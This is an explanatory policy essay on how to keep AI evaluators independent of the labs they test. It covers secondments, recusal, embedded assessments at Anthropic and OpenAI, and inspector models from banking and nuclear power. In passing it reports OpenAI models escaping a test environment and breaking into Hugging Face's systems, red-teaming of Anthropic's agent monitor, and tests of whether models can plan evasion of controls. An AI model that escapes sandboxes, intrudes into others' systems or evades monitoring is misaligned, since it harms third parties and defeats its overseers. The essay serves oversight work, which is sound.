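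Personal ties have also become a political issue. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider existing evaluation groups too close to the leading companies. One of the main outside investigators of an incident involving OpenAI is married to Paul Christiano, formerly of the US institute, who has since joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR, the evaluation group involved, said that he joined the board after the investigation ended and that METR takes no money from frontier labs. An Anthropic employee had also recently moved to METR.

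AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the field has always been small and that people from labs are well qualified to test models. Both points are true, but the conflict of interest remains. Still, a marriage or a former job doesn't show that someone softened a finding. None of this work on AI compares the judgements of evaluators who have ties to a lab with those of evaluators who don't, so nobody knows whether such ties affect judgements, or by how much.

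### Can an institute without powers stay close to labs?

Many public institutes have advised governments without regulating companies, and one can reasonably argue that this makes close ties with companies safe. Staff at an institute that can't issue licences can't offer a company one in return for a job. The institute may depend on companies to provide models voluntarily, and companies will probably show more to people they know and trust. If an evaluator is too generous to a company, ministers can still seek other advice.

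A company can care a great deal about an institute's advice, even when the institute has no power to order anything. If a lab expects to earn £20 million a week from a new model, a warning that persuades it to postpone the launch by six weeks delays £120 million in income. The lab therefore has a strong reason to stay on good terms with the person who writes the institute's next warning.

The argument is weaker still where testers and regulators share an organisation, as they do in the EU's AI Office. An evaluator there who hoped to join a lab could influence decisions that the lab has to obey. In the United States, according to Curi, companies were still working under a voluntary White House framework in September 2026 while they waited for legislation or further presidential action. If the government gave one body's test results legal force, that body's friendly relations with labs would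 immediately become a much more serious concern.

Friendships and habits formed during an exchange also outlast the rules in force at the time. An evaluator who spends 2026 at a lab may decide in 2029 whether that lab can release a model. An institute should therefore agree on its conflict-of-interest rules before it gains any powers, when labs have less reason to contest the rules.

A government institute could also have different staff develop testing methods and decide whether to issue warnings. Those who develop methods could go on postings fairly freely, while those who decide on warnings would follow stricter rules. A small institute may not have enough people to do this.

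### Which remedies work with only a few labs?

The usual remedy for a conflict of interest is recusal, in which a person stays out of decisions affecting an organisation they have ties to. It works reasonably well for returning evaluators if they have not all been to the same lab. An institute might have 12 evaluators, six of whom have returned from postings in the past two years and must not test their host lab's models. If two went to each of three labs, ten evaluators can still test any one of those labs' models, compared with only six if all the postings were at the same lab.

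Recusal also removes the evaluator who knows most about the lab. As a compromise, he could explain how the lab's systems work and suggest what to test, while colleagues score the results and write the conclusions. Recusal is less practical for a visitor from a lab, because her employer competes with almost every other company whose models the institute tests.

An institute could easily disclose each evaluator's recent postings and lab connections in its reports. Readers could then take these into account, but the evaluator's incentives would stay the same. The field is so small that readers who ignored everyone with a connection might have hardly any experts left to listen to.

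Selling shares works regardless of how many labs there are, but a secondee from a lab would still depend on it for her pay. An evaluator posted to a lab should not accept shares from it.

Governments also use **cooling-off periods**, during which former officials may not take certain jobs. US law makes senior bank examiners wait a year before they can work for a bank they were recently in charge of examining. The SEC's one-year rule is narrower. Its former senior officials may join a law firm immediately but can't appear before the SEC on behalf of clients during that year. POGO's *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm* points out that they can still give advice behind the scenes.

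PBS quotes Sheila Bair, a former head of one of the US bank regulators, calling for a lifetime ban on regulators joining institutions they have regulated. Amit Seru, one of the economists who studied bank regulators' CVs, doubts that the revolving door is the main reason regulation fails. He and his colleagues found that 88% of people who became bank regulators in 1988 stayed for at least three years, compared with 64% of those who started two decades later. They warn that limits on movement could make it even harder to keep good people, according to Chicago Booth's *How “Revolving Doors” between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight*. Tabakovic and Wollmann, whose results are much less favorable to the revolving door, also caution that cooling-off rules might deter talented applicants.

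The bank rule is bearable partly because an examiner barred from one American bank can apply to thousands of others. An evaluator barred from every frontier developer for a year would lose many of the jobs that suit her best. The institute could pay her during that year, but at a salary of £120,000 it would be spending as much on a former employee as on a working evaluator. A ban limited to labs she had recently tested or visited would be fairer, though with so few labs it might still cover most of them.

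The rule should also depend on what people did rather than on their salary. The payroll study suggests that officials keep their pay under a threshold to avoid restrictions, and an engineer on modest pay may have more influence over a test result than a senior manager.

Cooling-off periods are no use for a lab researcher on secondment, because the whole arrangement depends on her going straight back.

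Mixed teams are more promising. An institute could require that every important conclusion about a lab's model have the agreement of someone who has never worked at that lab, or preferably at any lab. The team could include an academic or a specialist from another part of government. It could also consult people who defend hospitals or power companies against cyberattacks, so that evaluators don't hear only from those who build the models.

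Two evaluators could score the same sample of a model's answers without seeing each other's marks. Suppose a returned evaluator rates 30 of 200 answers from his former host's model as dangerous, and a colleague rates 50 as dangerous. They would have to go through the disagreements, and either could turn out to be right. If the returned evaluator were consistently more lenient towards his former host but not towards other labs, his manager would have a good reason to reassign him.

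A small institute might need to borrow the second evaluator from another country's institute, and it would have to give that person enough time to do the work properly. The US patent office already required a supervisor to approve each junior examiner's decisions, but supervisors usually approved them with little scrutiny.

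## Can evaluators work inside labs without an exchange?

In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators get employee-like access to a lab's systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices, but keep working for their own organisation. Many of the conflicts in an exchange arise because a secondee works at one organisation while another pays her, and embedded assessment avoids some of them. An embedded evaluator would check how well a safeguards team was doing its job, rather than help the team do it as a secondee would.

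| | Evaluator on secondment to a lab | Embedded evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | A public institute, which expects them back | Usually a nonprofit evaluation group |
| Pay | The institute's salary | Their own organisation's salary, though the lab may supply computing power and a desk |
| Who directs the work | Mostly the lab | Their own organisation, within limits agreed with the lab |
| Loyalty | Divided between the institute and the host team | To their own organisation, though they may make friends at the lab |
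| Direction | Half of a two-way scheme | One way only |
| Right to publish | None, unless the agreement grants it | Usually yes, but the lab can remove some information |

### One evaluator, then six days

The nonprofit METR carried out the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer in March 2026. One of its researchers, David Rein, spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's AI agents, models that perform tasks with little supervision. According to METR (2026), Anthropic gave him substantial access and made staff available to answer his questions.

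Rein found several weaknesses Anthropic had not known about. The company fixed one within a day and some of the others later. None seriously undermined the main claims in its published risk report. He expected the monitoring to catch at least some, but not all, attacks by a badly misaligned model (one working against its developers' intentions), probably within days or weeks.

He also tested whether the models could tell good ideas for evading Anthropic's controls from bad ones. He gave them 16 of each, so guessing would score about 50%. The best model scored 59%, while a human specialist got about 90% on a sample of 12. The models of early 2026 were therefore poor at planning this kind of attack, which was partly why Rein was confident in the monitoring. A more capable model could make that finding out of date even if the monitoring didn't change.

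Rein's report was 26 pages long. Anthropic received all of it, but only some of his METR colleagues saw a redacted version. METR published more of the findings in May in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which also covered Google, Meta and OpenAI.

The second assessment followed an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, went to OpenAI to investigate how the models had behaved. Charnock and colleagues report that the visit grew from two planned days to six. The evaluators had to go through about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries, and the AI tools they used cost roughly $400,000. That is about twice the highest annual pay AISI advertised for technical staff in 2025.

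Being on site let the evaluators ask how OpenAI had put its data together and request a fuller set of transcripts. But they could not question the model involved or directly access data from the company's infrastructure. They also had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

### Anthropic's terms for METR

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. That October the company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had done this for six METR staff, giving them company equipment, workspace, and nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessors. Anthropic also said that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. It is also working with other evaluators, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and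 the consulting firm Accenture.

Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove certain sensitive information (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*). This is an improvement on the agreement under which Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, which allowed Anthropic to block publication altogether. Anthropic removed nothing from that review, but an evaluator who knows that the host can suppress a report may write a more cautious one.

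Within weeks, Anthropic used the right to remove information. In November METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

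METR had the right to say that this had happened, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers could see roughly where the gaps were but could not check the reasoning that depended on the missing evidence.

METR had close access to its host, Anthropic, and still disagreed with it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the report, METR accepted that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed a threshold that Anthropic uses as an early warning.

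### OpenAI's four agreements

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access. Two months later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company announced agreements with four organisations, whose tasks and terms differ a good deal.

| Evaluator | Task | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models try to subvert human control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
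| Transluce | Review OpenAI's own tests of model alignment | Six weeks from early December, with no published results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Goodfire | Analyse what happens inside models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some findings |

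Six people working for four months is 24 person-months, compared with the three weeks Rein spent at Anthropic. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly what conditions it worked under and how they limited its conclusions.

Goodfire is a company, and its role looks least like outside scrutiny. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought it seemed much like contract work. He also noted a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had said no. As a possible buyer, OpenAI is an awkward host for an independent evaluator, even after that refusal.

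The fullest account of the terms comes from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce, a nonprofit, takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. OpenAI must approve each evaluator and can check them for security problems and conflicts of interest. The evaluators will see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with the models' unedited reasoning. Transluce wrote that this access was "not comparable" to employee-like access.

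Other researchers made the same complaint in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. The company replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

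Apollo's evaluators can talk to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, the evaluators must tell OpenAI before having a substantial conversation. They can publish what they learn from conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently.

If an engineer mentions over lunch that his team always ignores a particular alarm, the evaluator could look for records showing this or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could publicly disclose the refusal and how it limited the report, but not what the engineer had said. Learning about unwritten habits is one of the best reasons to put an evaluator inside a lab, but these terms make such habits among the hardest things to report.

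### Access, time and the right to complain

Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation GovAI, set out the choices that a lab and its evaluators must make before an assessment begins. Their recommendations go well beyond what OpenAI has agreed to, and in some respects beyond Anthropic's terms.

On **access**, they want evaluators to see what a lab's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers can see. If the evaluators ask for more, the lab should agree or explain why not. METR's arrangement at Anthropic comes close to this. Under Transluce's agreement, OpenAI decides whether to grant each request, but Transluce will publish its requests and which ones OpenAI declined.

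The paper recommends continuous assessments because labs keep changing their models, monitoring systems and permissions. A review that ends in January can't test a repair made in February. Where continuous access isn't yet possible, the lab should allow regular visits with no fixed end date, and a further investigation after any serious incident. A lab could tidy up before a scheduled visit, as KPMG's auditors did with their files. Charnock and colleagues mention unannounced assessments, but no lab appears to have accepted them.

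The terms should cover access, security, independence and legal protection. Evaluators may need legal protection because a court can demand documents that both sides meant to keep private. A US federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. A lab that expects lawsuits may therefore prefer evaluators to write less down, which would make their conclusions harder to check.

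Charnock and colleagues suggest that a lab could have the right to withdraw before the evaluators publish anything. This might persuade a nervous company to take part, but it would serve the public badly, since labs would be most tempted to withdraw from the most damaging reports. Announcing every assessment at the start would help, because people would then ask what had happened to a missing report.

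They also want evaluators to publish a detailed report at least every three months, with their evidence, the main uncertainties and any advice that the lab has not followed. The lab could remove sensitive information but not findings it merely disliked. OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before publication, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A delay is sensible for a weakness that attackers could use, but harder to justify for a finding that the company's safety tests are unreliable if people are already using models that passed them.

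The last choice is what evaluators can do if the lab ignores them. The paper recommends going first to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board or another oversight body. Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the full, unredacted report. Charnock and colleagues would eventually have evaluators report very serious, unaddressed problems to a government body. Transluce's published terms include no such step, so a public institute might first learn of a problem from the report.

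Qualified organisations are also scarce. While evaluators are working inside a lab, they are unavailable for the pre-release testing that public institutes and nonprofits also need to do. METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it holds two competitors' secrets and faces much the same confidentiality problem as an institute.

### Independent of whom?

Embedded evaluators don't depend on the lab for their salaries, but they may depend on it in other ways. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued that METR is not, because it has too few staff and Anthropic could take away any authority it has. He also quoted METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that hosts some lab staff. An accountant with comparable ties to a client, he argued, would probably have to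 withdraw from the audit.

Gyges wrote this a month before Anthropic announced its terms. In later reports, METR answered part of his criticism by publishing a disagreement with Anthropic and saying openly that the company had removed important evidence. But he was right about authority, because if Anthropic ended the arrangement tomorrow, METR could do little except complain in public.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argued that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, so even an evaluator with complete access would have to rely heavily on judgement. If the evidence stays secret, other experts can't dispute that judgement or use it to develop better standards. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, according to EconoTimes'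 *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

Embedded assessment is still useful. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing finished models from outside could not have prevented the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Even a judgement based partly on secret evidence is better than none, as long as readers know how much of it they are taking on trust.

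### What resident inspectors can do

When Amodei made his promise, he pointed to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Nuclear power has a similar arrangement. The comparison is useful mainly for showing how much an evaluator's power depends on the law.

American examiners may look into all the affairs of a national bank and question its officers under oath. Teams of examiners work with the largest banks all year. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) places resident inspectors at nuclear power plants, usually at least two to a site. Its rules require the operator to give them a free office and the same immediate access as regular plant employees. Staff may not warn each other that an inspector has arrived, unless the inspector asks them to.

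"Employee-like access" has a long history, but the operator of a nuclear plant can't withdraw it, choose the inspectors or insist that they speak only to approved staff. If inspectors find a serious danger, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can order the plant to shut down.

Banks and nuclear operators also pay most of the cost of their own supervision, through compulsory fees. This is safer than letting a lab reimburse an institute for an evaluator's salary, because a bank that dislikes an examiner's report still has to pay. Governments could fund embedded assessments in the same way, by charging every frontier developer a fee that it must keep paying whatever the evaluators find.

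### Do residents go soft?

Regulators limit how long inspectors stay at one company to keep them from adopting its outlook. An NRC resident inspector can normally stay at one site for up to seven years. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, generally moves the examiner in charge of a large bank after five years.

The best-known evidence that working inside a firm softens supervisors' judgement comes from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which had staff inside some of the largest American banks before the 2008 financial crisis. Afterwards it asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out what had gone wrong. His 2009 report described supervisors who deferred too much to banks, avoided conflict and waited for agreement before acting. One person he interviewed said they saw regulatory capture set in within three weeks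 of starting the job.

If that is typical, moving people every five or seven years is far too slow. Rein's whole stay at Anthropic lasted three weeks.

Beim advised the New York Fed to encourage dissent and hire more outspoken experts. In 2011 it hired Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, and assigned her to Goldman Sachs. She concluded that the bank had no adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest, and said her superiors pressed her to change this finding. The New York Fed dismissed her after seven months. It denied that the finding was the reason, and a judge threw out her lawsuit. But Segarra had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings. Journalists published extracts in 2014, in which some of her colleagues sounded reluctant to challenge Goldman.

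These accounts are persuasive about the culture of one institution but are weaker evidence about the effects of stationing examiners inside banks. Beim relied on interviews after a disaster, and neither he nor Segarra compared resident examiners with similar examiners who worked elsewhere. Britain's financial regulator did not station staff inside banks, and it still missed the dangers at Northern Rock, a mortgage lender that needed rescuing in 2007. Segarra's dispute was also as much with managers at the New York Fed as with the bank, and moving examiners between banks would not have changed those managers.

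Rotation would also be difficult in AI because there are so few labs. The United States has more than 50 nuclear power sites, so an inspector can move many times without returning to the same one. With three labs and a move every year, an evaluator would return to the first lab in the fourth year, after learning the secrets of two of its competitors. Labs might accept this from government inspectors if the law required it, but they could easily refuse a nonprofit.

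Mixed teams might work better than rotation. Some evaluators could stay in place while others from outside reviewed their conclusions. Such teams would also help with evaluators returning from a posting.

### Government evaluators under the SAFE AI Act

The SAFE AI Act, a proposal in the US Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, bringing AI closer to the banking and nuclear models. It would also create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous AI models. In early December 2026 the act was still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) in Transformer, a publication about AI policy. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed it in the middle of 2027, the evaluators might not arrive until the end of 2028.

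Under such a law, evaluators would work for the public, and a lab could not send them away after a critical report. Their knowledge would also stay in government, where colleagues could use it to design tests for other labs. The government could pursue the problems they found without waiting for a public version of their report.

Because the regulator could block a model, its evaluators would need stricter rules on jobs and cooling-off periods than evaluators at a nonprofit that gives advice.

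The government would also need many more experts. Placing six evaluators in each of four labs would take 24 people. At $250,000 each, including overheads, they would cost $6 million a year, more than half the current $10 million budget of the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI.

### What the labs' researchers would miss

Evaluators who do embedded assessments learn much of what they would learn on a secondment about how a lab works. Their employer also benefits from their work immediately, rather than only after they return.

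Placing evaluators in labs without an exchange also avoids the leaks and divided loyalties that can come with hosting lab staff in a public institute. The lab can still hire an embedded evaluator whose work it admires, and six people who spend months in its offices will be easy to recruit.

A secondee may understand some things better than an embedded evaluator because she does the lab's work herself. An embedded evaluator can report that a safeguard fails too often, but someone who has spent nine months trying to build one may know which failures the team could fix in a week and which would require training a new model. She would also know how it feels to find a problem two days before a launch. That experience could make her too forgiving, but it could also help her recommend repairs that a lab will actually make.

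Public institutes may learn little from assessments by nonprofits, because an evaluator from METR or Apollo owes confidentiality to the lab. Even some of Rein's own colleagues could not read his report. A public institute gets only the published version unless the agreement gives it more. The scientists who returned from the National Science Foundation, by contrast, could go through a rejected proposal line by line with their colleagues. A lab could let evaluators brief a few institute staff in private if it trusted those staff to keep the information confidential.

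The largest loss with embedded assessment is that lab researchers get no experience of public work. They answer the evaluators' questions, and may learn from them what an outsider finds suspicious, but they never see an institute from the inside, as a secondee would.

Letting in more evaluators doesn't give a lab's own staff experience of working in government. If Anthropic gave 60 METR staff the access that six have now, its own researchers would still know government mainly from the questions it sends them.
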